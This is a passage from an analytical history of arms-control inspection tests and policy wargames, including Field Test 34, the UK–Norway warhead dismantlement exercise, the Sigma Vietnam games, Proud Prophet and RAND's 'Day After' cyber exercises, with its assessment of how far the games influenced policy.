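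Other problems were the kind that people usually find only by carrying out an inspection. Inspectors worked out the size of some weapons' cores from shipping containers that were unclassified because they were empty. One team collected a tiny sample of material from a work area after routine cleaning, and analysis revealed a secret. The agency recommended a purpose-built plant with general-purpose tools, covers over revealing features, blended uranium and much more thorough cleaning. It calculated that these changes would cut the exposure at the lowest level from 34 items to one. They would not help inspectors spot fakes, so the agency also recommended another full test before any inspection by foreigners.

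The Commission's staff had doubted beforehand that the test was worth the trouble, and afterward they saw no reason to change their minds. They pointed out that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium changed hands. That is a fair objection to the part of the test that involved fake weapons, but it makes the uranium measurements more important, and the inspectors got those wrong. The staff had also expected few surprises. A specialist could perhaps have guessed the general pattern, but is less likely to have guessed the numbers.

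Like the games of the period, the test was limited by having only American participants. The inspectors had even taken a refresher course in American weapon design, which Soviet inspectors would not have had. But outsiders can check the test's reasoning much more easily than that of most wargames. Aftergood notes in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* that the records run to more than a thousand pages.

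### When the negotiations changed direction

The Soviet Union had turned down versions of the uranium offer for years, and no agreement followed the test. By then the assumptions behind Cloud Gap were out of date as well.

The first plans for field tests assumed general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up nearly all their forces in stages. So did most of the early research at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to the agency. By the end of 1963, the ban on nuclear tests above ground and the hotline between Washington and Moscow had shown that progress would come through small separate measures, and the agency began to reorganise its research. Four of the seven completed field tests still dealt with limits on general-purpose forces, such as tanks and tactical aircraft. Field Test 34 did concern a partial measure, but it needed foreign inspectors inside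 a weapons plant.

Thinking about inspection also changed. Early studies assumed that inspectors on the ground would have to provide all the assurance, as if the United States had no means of its own for watching the Soviet Union. Analysts working from that assumption arrived at inspections so intrusive that they doubted any government would accept them. Later studies relied more on these national technical means. On 6 October 1967, two weeks before Field Test 34 ended, Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, acknowledged that an agreement on strategic missiles might have to depend on them. Congress had just made the Pentagon withdraw from Cloud Gap, and the agency continued the tests alone. In 1972 the two powers signed their first limits on strategic missiles and relied on national technical means to verify them.

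Some of the work outlasted the treaties it was meant for. Measurements of what a person with a Geiger counter can tell about a closed bomb apply under any agreement that allows the inspection. A plan for how many inspectors should live on an Army base depends on the terms of a particular treaty, and Europe had no treaty limiting tanks and combat aircraft until 1990. The agency later tested a tamper-resistant data link that would let an unattended sensor report from a nuclear site, which was useful under almost any agreement that both sides would tolerate.

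The influence of the missile-factory test is less clear. The test was partly meant to show whether inspectors kept at the edge of a plant could track what went in and out. In 1987 the treaty on intermediate-range missiles stationed inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in each country. The two arrangements are closely similar, but that does not prove that the negotiators used the test's results.

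Johns Hopkins University wrote a paper study of how international organisations might verify several American proposals, including the first stage of general disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, used parts of the study to draft procedures for chemical processing plants. The agency's board adopted the procedures in 1966.

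The research may also have helped to change the agency's goal. The agency said that another Johns Hopkins study, on keeping the peace in a disarmed world, strengthened its decision to concentrate on partial measures by laying out the obstacles to going further. It had a motive for saying so, since members of Congress kept asking what its research was good for. Still, working out an unrealistic treaty in detail is plausibly a good way to find out why it is unrealistic.

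### A simulated world of many nuclear powers

Meanwhile, political scientists were trying to simulate the spread of nuclear weapons that arms control was supposed to prevent. Brody (1963), in *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, studied how the international system might change if many more countries acquired the bomb. His work was part of the Inter-Nation Simulation, a research project in which people governed invented countries under partly fixed rules.

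Later history can neither confirm nor refute such a simulation, because the simulation concerns what would follow if nuclear weapons spread widely, and they have not. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1963 and nine have them now, a much slower spread than many people feared at the time.

Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, argues that a simulation's validity depends on its purpose. He separates predicting the effects of policies that governments could adopt today from designing new arrangements to reach some goal. Games are poor at supplying the probabilities that prediction needs, but design mostly needs a model that people can alter and run again, which is easy with an invented world. By that standard, a simulation like Brody's is more useful for drafting rules for a world with many nuclear powers than for forecasting such a world.

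### Inspectors return, with restrictions

By the late 1980s, governments were seriously negotiating on-site inspections again. Those preparing for a ban on chemical weapons held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. Under a ban, inspectors would need to be able to demand entry to places that might have nothing to do with chemical weapons but held other secrets, and the trials helped negotiators work out how to allow this. The solution in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is known as managed access. The host government may cover up equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns another way.

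Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect, especially if the inspectors come from a country without any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire the weapons, so these inspectors must not learn how a warhead works, even if the host is willing to show them. The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes their work as the first time that a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons had tried to collaborate on such research.

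The British and Norwegians invented two countries for the exercise. Torland had ten Odin-type nuclear bombs left and invited Luvania, which had none, to verify that it was dismantling one of them. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, the reverse of their real positions. Swapping roles meant that no Norwegian had to inspect anything British, and it let each side experience some of the other's difficulties. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the "Atomic Weapons Laboratory" was a set of mock-up facilities in Norway.

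The two countries built a device called an information barrier to check a sealed container without revealing its contents. A detector measures the gamma rays coming from the container, and a computer compares them with what the declared material should give off. A green light comes on if they match and a red light if they don't. The device deletes the measurements immediately. The inspectors see only the light, so they have to trust the machine. For this reason, the two sides designed it together and made its parts easy to remove and examine.

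The British team first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on procedures, and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling over several days. Before entering the secure area, they gave up their phones and watches and acted out changing into Torland's clothes. They took notes on numbered pads, which their hosts read afterwards. They sealed containers and rooms, put a dab of glitter in glue on each seal, and photographed the pattern so that a replaced seal would look different in the next photograph.

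Much of what they learned was practical. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Torland covered tools it would need for the dismantling, so the inspectors could neither seal them nor see what else might be under the cover. At times inspectors outnumbered escorts, so an inspector could have taken a measurement with nobody watching. Both sides thought they had settled most questions on the first visit, then discovered many details they still had to negotiate.

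This last discovery is more like the result of a wargame than of a field test, and so were the shifts in bargaining power. The Luvanians reminded their hosts that Torland had invited them, which slightly weakened Torland's position. Over time, the Luvanians also began to feel that the rest of the world would judge their report, and felt pressure to deliver what they had promised. When they kept asking for more than the agreement covered, Torland became less accommodating, although relations between the people in the room grew friendlier.

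At the end both teams had high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what their report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and the procedures. That confidence deserves some suspicion, because Torland cooperated throughout, and an exercise with an honest host can show that a procedure is workable but not that it would catch a cheat. The participants identified moments when Torland could have diverted material, but they could only discuss whether a real host would have dared to. In 1967, by contrast, the hosts cheated on purpose so the agency could count how often the inspectors noticed.

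Luvania's inspectors also could not establish that the object they had followed was a bomb in the first place. The green light showed only that the container held the declared material, and the paperwork relied on Torland's word. The two countries call this the initialisation problem and did not claim to have solved it. The officers at Pantex had faced much the same difficulty with the Hawk warhead.

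The exercise changed what the two countries worked on next. Its report suggests dividing the host's staff, so that some escort the inspectors while others help with the technical work, and automating the comparison of photographs. In December 2010, the two countries held a narrower exercise in Britain instead of rehearsing the whole process again (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). They also planned to make the information barrier check the plutonium's grade and minimum mass as well as its presence. By 2015, confidence in verification had become a separate area of research, alongside managed access and information barriers (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015).

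Two nuclear-armed states can go further, because each already knows how to build a warhead. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States, playing Tachonia, and Britain, playing Avalonia, rehearsed a treaty in 2010 and 2011. They negotiated which measuring equipment to use, and then the detailed procedures for using it, before carrying out a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the American agency now responsible for the weapons plants, also lists an exercise at Pantex, where inspectors had struggled to identify the fakes half a century earlier.

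According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, Norway has since shared what it learned with a larger group of countries, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. No treaty has yet required a state to dismantle its warheads in front of foreign inspectors, so no one has tested these procedures on a government with something to hide.

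## Two warnings and their reception: Vietnam and Proud Prophet

While the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was sending inspectors to missile factories, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were running political-military games about Vietnam, most of them before or during the American escalation there. In one Sigma game after another, bombing failed to defeat North Vietnam, but President Johnson's government bombed it anyway. Two decades later, a game called Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear war with half a billion imagined deaths, and participants say it changed American strategy. The two cases offer some evidence about when a government acts on a game, though historians can read much more of the record of the Sigma games than of Proud Prophet.

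### The Sigma games

The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran the Sigma series between 1962 and 1967. The first game dealt mainly with Laos, although play spread to Vietnam. The 1964 and 1965 games were about whether and how to escalate in Vietnam, and the 1966 and 1967 games were about negotiating a way out. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), each game took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run.

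The format resembled Bloomfield's at MIT. The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people, two moves and free-form adjudication. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam. Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and a yellow team played China. The Joint Staff thought the subject important enough to run another game that September. The second game had no yellow team, and Blue and Red each had a group of senior officials who set policy and a working group that carried it out.

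The players were unusually senior. They included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman General Earle Wheeler, Air Force chief General Curtis LeMay, and CIA director John McCone.

Blue's players repeatedly turned to bombing North Vietnam, and to some extent Laos and Cambodia, hoping to break the enemy's morale without fighting a larger war. In the September game, their aircraft destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the organisers' original list and mined the harbour at Haiphong, but Red's forces kept moving into the South. By the last day, Blue had begun bombing China, and its players were arguing among themselves about nuclear weapons.

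The red team in 1962 had explained that this kept happening because its players were trying to win, even if it took years, while Blue seemed to be trying to avoid defeat. The organisers concluded from that game that any American troops sent into such a war would be there for some time. Later reports added that the president would need strong support from Congress and the public.

The president would have had to declare a national emergency to raise the troops that Blue sent in the September 1964 game. This conclusion did not depend on the umpires' judgement.

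### How much the games foresaw

At the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public discussion of the Sigma records, Jacob Ganz called the games almost clairvoyant. In one of his examples, American Marines land at Da Nang in the game on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers wrote the landing into the scenario before play began in September 1964. They were predicting what their own side would do next, and they presumably knew the Pentagon's contingency plans.

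Accounts differ on the origin of another famous forecast, of 500,000 American troops in Vietnam and mass protests at home. William Sullivan, a diplomat who played in the series, remembered a game in the spring of 1963 that ended in an imagined 1970 with that many troops stuck in Vietnam and riots against the draft. Schneider's group has found no record of a 1963 game except one scheduled for 31 October. Some historians attribute the same number to the April 1964 game. The forecast may well be genuine, but it is unclear which players made it and how they arrived at it.

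The finding about bombing matters more, because it concerned what the enemy would do, and the umpires had to use their judgement about that. Schneider thinks they mostly guessed in the right direction, and that a hundred more runs might have produced very different results. She and Ganz stress how consistent the finding was across different scenarios, rules and players. That makes a fluke less likely, but the umpires may still have shared a belief from one game to the next, which was Rubel's objection to counting how often a finding recurs.

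Schneider suggests RAND research as one source of such a belief. RAND researchers had interviewed about 145 captured or defecting Viet Cong and concluded that the insurgents were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonial masters. Some of the officials who commissioned this work or were briefed on it played on the red team. But RAND presented its results in Washington after the naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, so they can hardly explain what happened in the April game.

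Mark Moyar, a historian on the panel who is more sympathetic to the generals, objects that the games hardly explored the alternatives. Blue mostly increased the pressure gradually, whereas the Joint Chiefs wanted a sudden heavy blow. Moyar would also have liked to see an invasion of North Vietnam. He is right that the games can't show that a strategy nobody played would have failed. The September game is some evidence against him, because Blue destroyed all the listed targets, but it did so over several moves, while LeMay proposed hitting nearly a hundred targets in 16 days. Another game could not have settled the matter either, because an umpire would still have had to decide how Hanoi reacted.

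Players could discover in the games that the war would be long and costly, but not whether losing would be worse, which Johnson also had to weigh. Most of the games assumed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would fall too, and used this as the reason for fighting.

### Where the warning stopped

McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that playing the games had made them less confident about bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent wargame had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic", as Schneider and Ganz report. "Demonstrated" is too strong for an outcome an umpire had decided, but it was reasonable for Ball to use the game to make supporters of the bombing explain why they expected a different result.

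On 5 October 1964 Ball sent a long memorandum to Rusk, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists the memorandum's four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, Ball remembered that only about five copies existed and that McNamara treated his copy "like a poisonous snake". The four men discussed it on two Saturday afternoons. Ball did not press to show it to Johnson, who was busy with his election campaign. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, later said that Johnson himself had asked for the memorandum on 3 October, but the department's historians found no record of a meeting that day.

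Ball eventually made the argument to the president in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*. He wrote that the government would move towards more and more sensitive targets, however firmly it meant to limit the bombing. Blue's players had done something similar. Ball presented his prediction as a personal judgement that he could not strictly prove.

Officials used evidence from the games in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council, but Schneider and Ganz have found no sign that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson. Johnson may still have heard about the games without anyone writing it down, since he did a lot of business over lunch with a few advisers.

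LeMay, McNamara and Bundy rejected the results for different reasons. LeMay thought the umpires gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to calculations of damage, and Bundy found the results too pessimistic. LeMay's complaint is the most serious, because the umpires had no measurements to show him. McNamara's is weaker, because in September Blue had already done all the damage its target list allowed. The remaining question was whether the leaders in Hanoi would give in, which depended on the human reactions McNamara wanted to discount.

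Doubts about the method do not seem to have been the real obstacle. RAND's interviews in Vietnam were better evidence, because they did not depend on umpires, but they had no more effect. According to the panellist Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work there, McNamara was much more receptive to a later RAND analyst, Leon Gouré, who told him that air power was wearing down the Viet Cong. Gouré's colleagues disputed that claim. This suggests that McNamara judged the research more by its conclusions than by its methods.

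Schneider's main hypothesis is that the April game kept the Joint Chiefs busy and its result hardly mattered, which would explain why such senior people took part and the result was then ignored. The idea comes from *Dereliction of Duty*, a history of the period by the retired general H. R. McMaster, who was also on the panel. William Bundy later described the Vietnam planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before the election, and the game took place during that planning. The hypothesis fits Johnson's wish to keep Vietnam quiet until November, but Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, and nobody has produced a document showing that an official arranged the game to keep the Chiefs busy.

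By 1965 the games came too late to influence Johnson's decision on sending a large ground force to Vietnam. He held his main meetings on the question on 21 and 22 July, that summer's Sigma game began on 26 July, and he announced his decision on the 28th. The organisers had planned to spend several hours going over the results with senior officials but got only 30 minutes, and the game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in his final report.

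An earlier and fuller briefing might have changed nothing. Moyar argues that Johnson already expected a long and bloody war that would reduce his support, and went ahead because he thought the United States would lose most of East Asia if it lost South Vietnam. If Moyar is right, the games' main finding would not have been new to Johnson, and their designers had assumed the one belief he might have reconsidered, that the loss of South Vietnam would spread to the rest of the region.

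### Proud Prophet

Thomas Schelling wanted the people who would make the decisions in a nuclear crisis to practise making them. He had proposed a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, and McNamara had opposed it. In November 1981 he put the idea to Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, and General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official who taught at the US Army War College, tells the story in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. (Frank Jones, the author, is not the general.)

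Strategists inside and outside the Pentagon were offering Weinberger many ways to fight the Soviet Union. Some wanted to fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or to launch missiles as soon as sensors reported an attack. Others proposed attacking the Soviet leadership, or striking bases in the Far East in response to an invasion of Europe. Weinberger had set up a small strategy group under the defence analyst Phillip Karber to compare such ideas. The game was meant to test the existing war plans in a simulated crisis, and to show Weinberger and the chairman what their own roles in a crisis would be like.

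Weinberger agreed to play on condition that almost nobody knew. He thought players would behave differently if they knew he was there, and a leak could alarm Moscow. Karber therefore stood in for him, and a retired Air Force general, Ray Sitton, stood in for General John Vessey, who had replaced Jones as chairman. Each morning Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned, described the situation and collected Weinberger's and Vessey's decisions. Schelling directed the control team. Red followed Soviet war plans as American specialists understood them, while Blue followed NATO's doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war.

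Accounts of Proud Prophet's dates disagree. War Room has the fighting start on 13 June 1983 and continue around the clock for 12 days, "over seven weeks". Twelve continuous days would have ended on 24 June, while seven weeks would have lasted into August. The National Defense University, which ran the game, wrote in its January 1984 after-action report that twelve days of play were spread over seven weeks. Other accounts put the opening day on 2 May. Seven weeks from then ends on 20 June, so 13 June was probably the start of the last and most intense part of the game.

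### From eleven shells to general war

In the first four simulated days, Soviet forces mobilised under cover of a large training exercise and secretly attacked Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological weapon. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible, and moved its troops into defensive positions. When the Soviet Union and its allies invaded, NATO held the centre and south of the line but gave way in the north. The Soviet side then used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases to reduce the number of aircraft attacking its tanks.

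On the fifth day, with Soviet troops near Hamburg, Weinberger authorised 11 nuclear artillery shells, each with an explosive force of less than a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviet advance paused. Red answered with nuclear shells, partly to stop NATO from bringing up reinforcements. For a few days both sides kept their nuclear strikes near the front, and it seemed they might not escalate further.

Instead the strikes spread along the line and then behind it, as aircraft and missiles delivered much larger warheads. Three days of nuclear fighting destroyed Bonn, Hamburg, the air bases in the region and dozens of bridges over the river Oder. The two commands used a hotline to tell each other that their strikes were limited, but neither side believed the messages.

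By the fifth day of nuclear fighting, both sides were using strategic warheads, the largest they had, on the Low Countries, Germany, Poland and the Soviet territory around Kaliningrad. Two days later, the strikes had reached France and England. The planners were still aiming at military targets, but Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland had been destroyed. Warheads had also fallen on Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. Weinberger then ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, a general nuclear response. The organisers estimated half a billion deaths from the strikes and expected at least as many again from radiation and hunger.

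This result differs sharply from the restraint Pauly found in the games of 1958 to 1972. Much of the difference may come from the instructions. NATO's doctrine had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. Blue's players followed them in order because they were testing the plan. A game played this way is good evidence that the plan could destroy the countries it was supposed to defend. It is weaker evidence of what Weinberger would have done with real cities at stake, and weaker still of how Moscow would have acted.

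Jones writes that the game revealed an American misunderstanding of Soviet doctrine, because the plan assumed Red would accept a ceasefire and Red instead retaliated massively. But Red's players, like those on the Soviet teams at RAND and MIT, were Americans, so the game exposed a disagreement between two groups of Americans.

The misread messages are probably the most useful result. Moyar traces the gradual bombing of North Vietnam to Schelling's idea that a measured use of force can send a signal that a rational opponent will understand. In the game Schelling umpired, both sides sent such signals and explained them in words, but their opponents still misread them. Schneider says that American players in recent games about AI and cyber conflict still favor such carefully graduated strategies.

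### What changed afterwards

Paul Bracken, who later wrote about the game in *The Second Nuclear Age*, was assigned to walk around during play and record what he saw. He reports that Weinberger and Vessey found many of the strategies irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and rejected them immediately. They dropped launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons, and stopped expecting limited strikes to bring a ceasefire. Vessey is said to have spent the following years revising the war plans, with more emphasis on conventional forces. Some accounts also credit the game with Reagan's milder language about the Soviet Union and with new attention to his missile-defence programme.

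Almost all of this depends on the accounts of Bracken and Karber. They were in a position to know, but Karber had built the game and Bracken was part of its staff, and both described its effects long afterwards. The after-action report could have been an independent check, but the Pentagon blacked out the findings and their practical implications before releasing it in 2012. The released pages can confirm who took part and how Red planned its war, but not what Weinberger decided to do differently.

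Dates provide a partial check on Bracken's account. Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983, before the game, so the game cannot have inspired it. NATO's doctrine did not change immediately. That November the alliance ran Able Archer 83, a scripted exercise in requesting and receiving permission to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2016), a group that gets government records declassified, published the scenario. NATO's commanders fail to stop an invasion, request "initial limited use" of nuclear weapons to send a message, find that the enemy keeps coming, and two days later carry out a much larger attack. This is the strategy that Weinberger had supposedly abandoned five months earlier. The exercise does not refute Bracken, because Weinberger could not rewrite a whole alliance's doctrine in five months and staff had presumably planned the exercise long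 in advance. But "threw out" can describe only what two men, and perhaps their own planners, were willing to consider.

Able Archer is another possible cause of Reagan's change of tone, since some Soviet officers may have mistaken the exercise for cover for a real attack. A presidential advisory board reviewed the intelligence in 1990 and had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It cited more than 36 Soviet reconnaissance flights, the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and a week in which the Warsaw Pact grounded nearly all its other aircraft, apparently to keep them ready for combat. A 1984 US intelligence estimate had played down the danger, and the board called that estimate overconfident. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no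 immediate threat of war, although he had considered the larger series of NATO exercises that ended with it the most dangerous of all. The evidence for an unusual alert is good, but it is much less clear that any top Soviet leader believed an attack was coming, because careful officers might have taken the same precautions against an attack they thought unlikely. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders really feared an American first strike.

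Bracken's more modest claim is easier to accept. He says Weinberger mainly learned how unprepared the government was for a crisis, because nobody understood how one would develop. Weinberger had approved 11 small shells in the game and then saw Europe destroyed within a week, which could well have convinced him of this without the need for a report.

### When a game changes policy

The two cases look different partly because of which archives are open. Researchers can trace Sigma's results from office to office and see where they stopped being passed on. If the same happened to Proud Prophet's results, any document showing this may still be secret. Even so, if the participants' account is roughly right, three differences could explain why Proud Prophet's warning had more influence.

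The most obvious difference is who played. Johnson was not in the Sigma games, so he had to hear the results from others, and the people closest to him disliked them. Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet himself. But seniority alone was not enough, since Bundy and LeMay both played in 1964 and rejected the result, while McCone took it seriously. Weinberger had asked to be taught, and he played in secret, so he could change his mind without embarrassment. His own decisions also led to the disaster in the game, which made it harder to blame foolish players.

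Keeping a wargame's result from the president can stop it from affecting policy, but a widely publicized result may not affect policy either. Schneider and Ganz compare Sigma with recent think-tank games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which any president would know about because newspapers have reported them widely and members of Congress have played them. Yet when Schneider and Ganz were writing in 2024, the United States had not enlarged its munitions stocks in response, and Taiwan had not much changed its defense plans.

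Whether the result suited existing plans probably mattered more. Gradual bombing appealed to Johnson's advisers because it avoided both withdrawal and a full-scale war. Accepting the Sigma results would have left them with only those two options just before an election. Proud Prophet discredited proposals that were mostly not being carried out, so they were easy to drop, and the Reagan administration was already paying for stronger conventional forces. The result did conflict with an established commitment in NATO's doctrine, and there is no sign that the doctrine changed quickly.

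The timing also differed. Weinberger played in peacetime with no decision due that month, while the Sigma players met as the government was moving into a war. With only two cases that differ in all these ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The best guess is that a game is most likely to influence a plan when the person who can change the plan plays before committing to it, and when changing course is easy.

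The kind of evidence a game produces may also affect its reception. LeMay could dismiss the Sigma results because umpires had decided what the bombs achieved. Eligible Receiver 97, a later exercise, would have been harder for him to dismiss because its red team broke into the Pentagon's own computer networks.

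## Cyber exercises and the "Day After" method, 1993 to the present

Two years before Eligible Receiver, RAND ran a series of exercises about computer attacks. Players read a scenario, argued about it and edited a memo to the president, without touching a real network. RAND had built this format, the "Day After" method, to study the spread of nuclear weapons. It now uses the method for exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

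### How the method works

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would affect American strategy. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) set out to map the opinions of the people in Washington who help make defence policy, such as officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. Reading the literature would have covered only the few who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire because they could not draw a random sample and because percentages would look more precise than they were. They also decided against a game with two opposing sides, because two such games can start from the same crisis and go in different directions, which makes it hard to compare the groups.

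The "Day After" format has three steps. Groups of 6 to 12 people play advisers who meet shortly before the president's National Security Council does. On "the day of", something important has changed. For example, several governments may now control parts of the old Soviet arsenal. The group writes the president a memo setting out the options. On "the day after", somebody in the same crisis has used a nuclear weapon, and the group writes another memo. Then the players return to "the day before", months or years earlier, and ask what the government should do now to make the crisis less likely or less harmful.

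Nobody plays the enemy. The organisers write all the events in advance, so every group faces the same "day after" whatever it recommended on "the day of". Schelling's standard for a game requires two separate centres of decision. This method doesn't meet it and is better described as a "tabletop exercise". The organisers get answers they can compare, but they lose the surprises that a live opponent might produce.

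RAND used four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one. Most groups favoured fighting in the Middle East and Korea, preferably without nuclear weapons, and staying out of the other two conflicts. Many participants doubted that a large nuclear arsenal still made the United States safer. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their results were statistically relevant, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought. That is reasonable, because one group is enough to show that an opinion exists. But the participants' confidence in conventional weapons came partly from the 1991 Gulf War, so it may have been typical only of Washington in those years.

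### The Day After... in Cyberspace

In January 1995 the Pentagon set up a board on information warfare, a loose term that covered attacks on computer networks, and asked RAND to identify the main issues. Molander, Riddile and Wilson describe in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996) how they adapted the method. They considered scenarios about China and Taiwan, Russian organised crime and a revolution in Mexico, but chose a crisis in the Persian Gulf because senior players would find it credible and RAND could reuse the structure of an exercise it had already tested. The choice also fits Barringer and Whaley's advice to put one unfamiliar thing into a familiar world.

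More than 170 people took part between February and June 1995. RAND staff tried out the first versions, and later players included four-star officers, assistant secretaries and chief executives of technology companies. The report's table lists seven sessions, but its summary gives the number as six. The shorter brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), gives it as three, probably the last ones, which had the most senior players.

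The crisis takes place in May 2000. Iran fails to persuade other oil producers to cut output, begins to mobilise its army and tells the Gulf states to end their military agreements with the United States. Most of Cairo loses power for several hours. Telephones fail in northern California and Oregon, and a refinery explodes in Saudi Arabia. In Maryland a high-speed train hits a freight train that someone has apparently misrouted by breaking into the rail control system, and more than 60 people die. Some of the evidence points to Iran and some to Americans who oppose a war.

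The president has decided to send troops. In the first step, which lasts about 50 minutes, the players advise him on protecting the networks that the deployment depends on, and on whether to use two American plans for attacking Iran's computers and communications. The second step begins with more disasters. Cash machines in Georgia randomly add thousands of dollars to people's accounts or deduct thousands from them, an airliner crashes in Chicago after its flight software fails, and corrupt data ruins the schedule for moving troops. Rebels attempt a coup in Saudi Arabia, and the telephones in Washington stop working. After another 50 minutes, the players return to 1995.

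In the first versions, Iranian forces were already moving into Saudi Arabia, and the attacks inside the United States had a clearer link to Iran. Many groups recommended major military action. The designers then turned down what they called the "rheostat" on open Iranian aggression and made the domestic crisis worse. Later groups found it much harder to recommend decisive action.

This is probably the exercise's most informative result, because it compares two versions of the same crisis. It suggests that officials hesitate when they do not know who is attacking. But the designers changed several things at once, and the later players were more senior. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary one condition at a time, as a later experiment on cyber weapons and nuclear crises did. Molander and colleagues call the hesitation a "paralytic effect", which makes it sound like a failure,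 but it may have been good judgement, since the players did not know whether Iran had caused the train crash.

### What the players recommended

Molander and colleagues list seven defining features of the new kind of warfare. Attacks are cheap, and they blur the line between war and crime. Attackers can manipulate what the public believes. Intelligence agencies do not know whom to watch, and nobody can tell quickly whether an attack is under way. Allies and the American homeland are both vulnerable. The designers had built these features into the scenario, so the players could only confirm that they found them plausible.

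The third step produced more useful material, because the players had to say what they would do in the real world. They broadly agreed that someone in the White House should take charge and that the government should immediately assess the risks. The report also recommends working out what government should do and what it should leave to industry, and revising national security and military strategy to account for attacks at home.

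The most ambitious proposal was a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a combination of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country working during an attack. One comment summed up the players' view: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." The idea came from the designers, who had written into the scenario's background that the government set up such a network in 1999. Even so, one of the seven groups in the June session considered it neither feasible nor affordable. Another wanted the government to leave most protection to network owners, who had their own reasons to invest in it, but still wanted the Pentagon to look after a minimum network. Players also disagreed strongly about whether to combine domestic policing with foreign intelligence.

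Outside experts also had doubts. In Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare*, the defence analyst John Pike objected to protecting the government's networks while leaving everyone else's open. Pike partly misread the proposal, which included incentives for private owners. The security specialist John Pescatore called the White House office a "bureaucratic" response and pointed out that almost no money was available for defending networks. His point about money was harder to answer, because the exercise did not make players choose between this threat and others.

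RAND continued the work. Anderson and Hearn (1996), in *An exploration of cyberspace security R&D investment strategies for DARPA*, used a second version of the exercise to examine which security research the Pentagon's research agency should fund. Molander, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Strategic Information Warfare Rising*, tried to develop a common strategy and policy framework for the Defense Department.

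### Did the players learn, or did the format persuade them?

During the sessions, Molander and colleagues collected eight opinions about the threat, ranging from the view that it would never be a problem to the view that a few smart people could already cripple the country. In almost every group, the consensus moved towards the more alarming views as the exercise went on. The short brief reports that players took the danger "far more seriously the more they learned about the subject".

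Some of this was probably learning. Many players arrived with little experience of the subject, and an official who discovers that no agency is responsible for responding to an attack has good reason to worry more. The authors, who spent much longer on the subject than the players, say the same thing happened to them.

But the format pushes opinion in the same direction. The second step has to be worse than the first, so players read about more disasters as the exercise goes on. No group received a version in which most of the attacks failed. The designers also admit that they deliberately packed the most severe threats they had come across into one short period. The third step then asks for recommendations while the disasters are still fresh, and the designers explain its purpose with Samuel Johnson's remark that the prospect of hanging concentrates the mind. This may help busy officials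 make decisions, but the results are poor evidence of how much they should worry.

The organisers also noticed the shift in opinion, but they report no measurements of individual players' views. In a better test, they would have asked each player privately before the exercise, immediately afterwards and six months later. They would also have given some groups the same technical briefing without the crisis, and others a crisis in which the defences mostly worked. Without such comparisons, the best guess is that players learned about real gaps in government but also came away overestimating the likelihood of a catastrophe.

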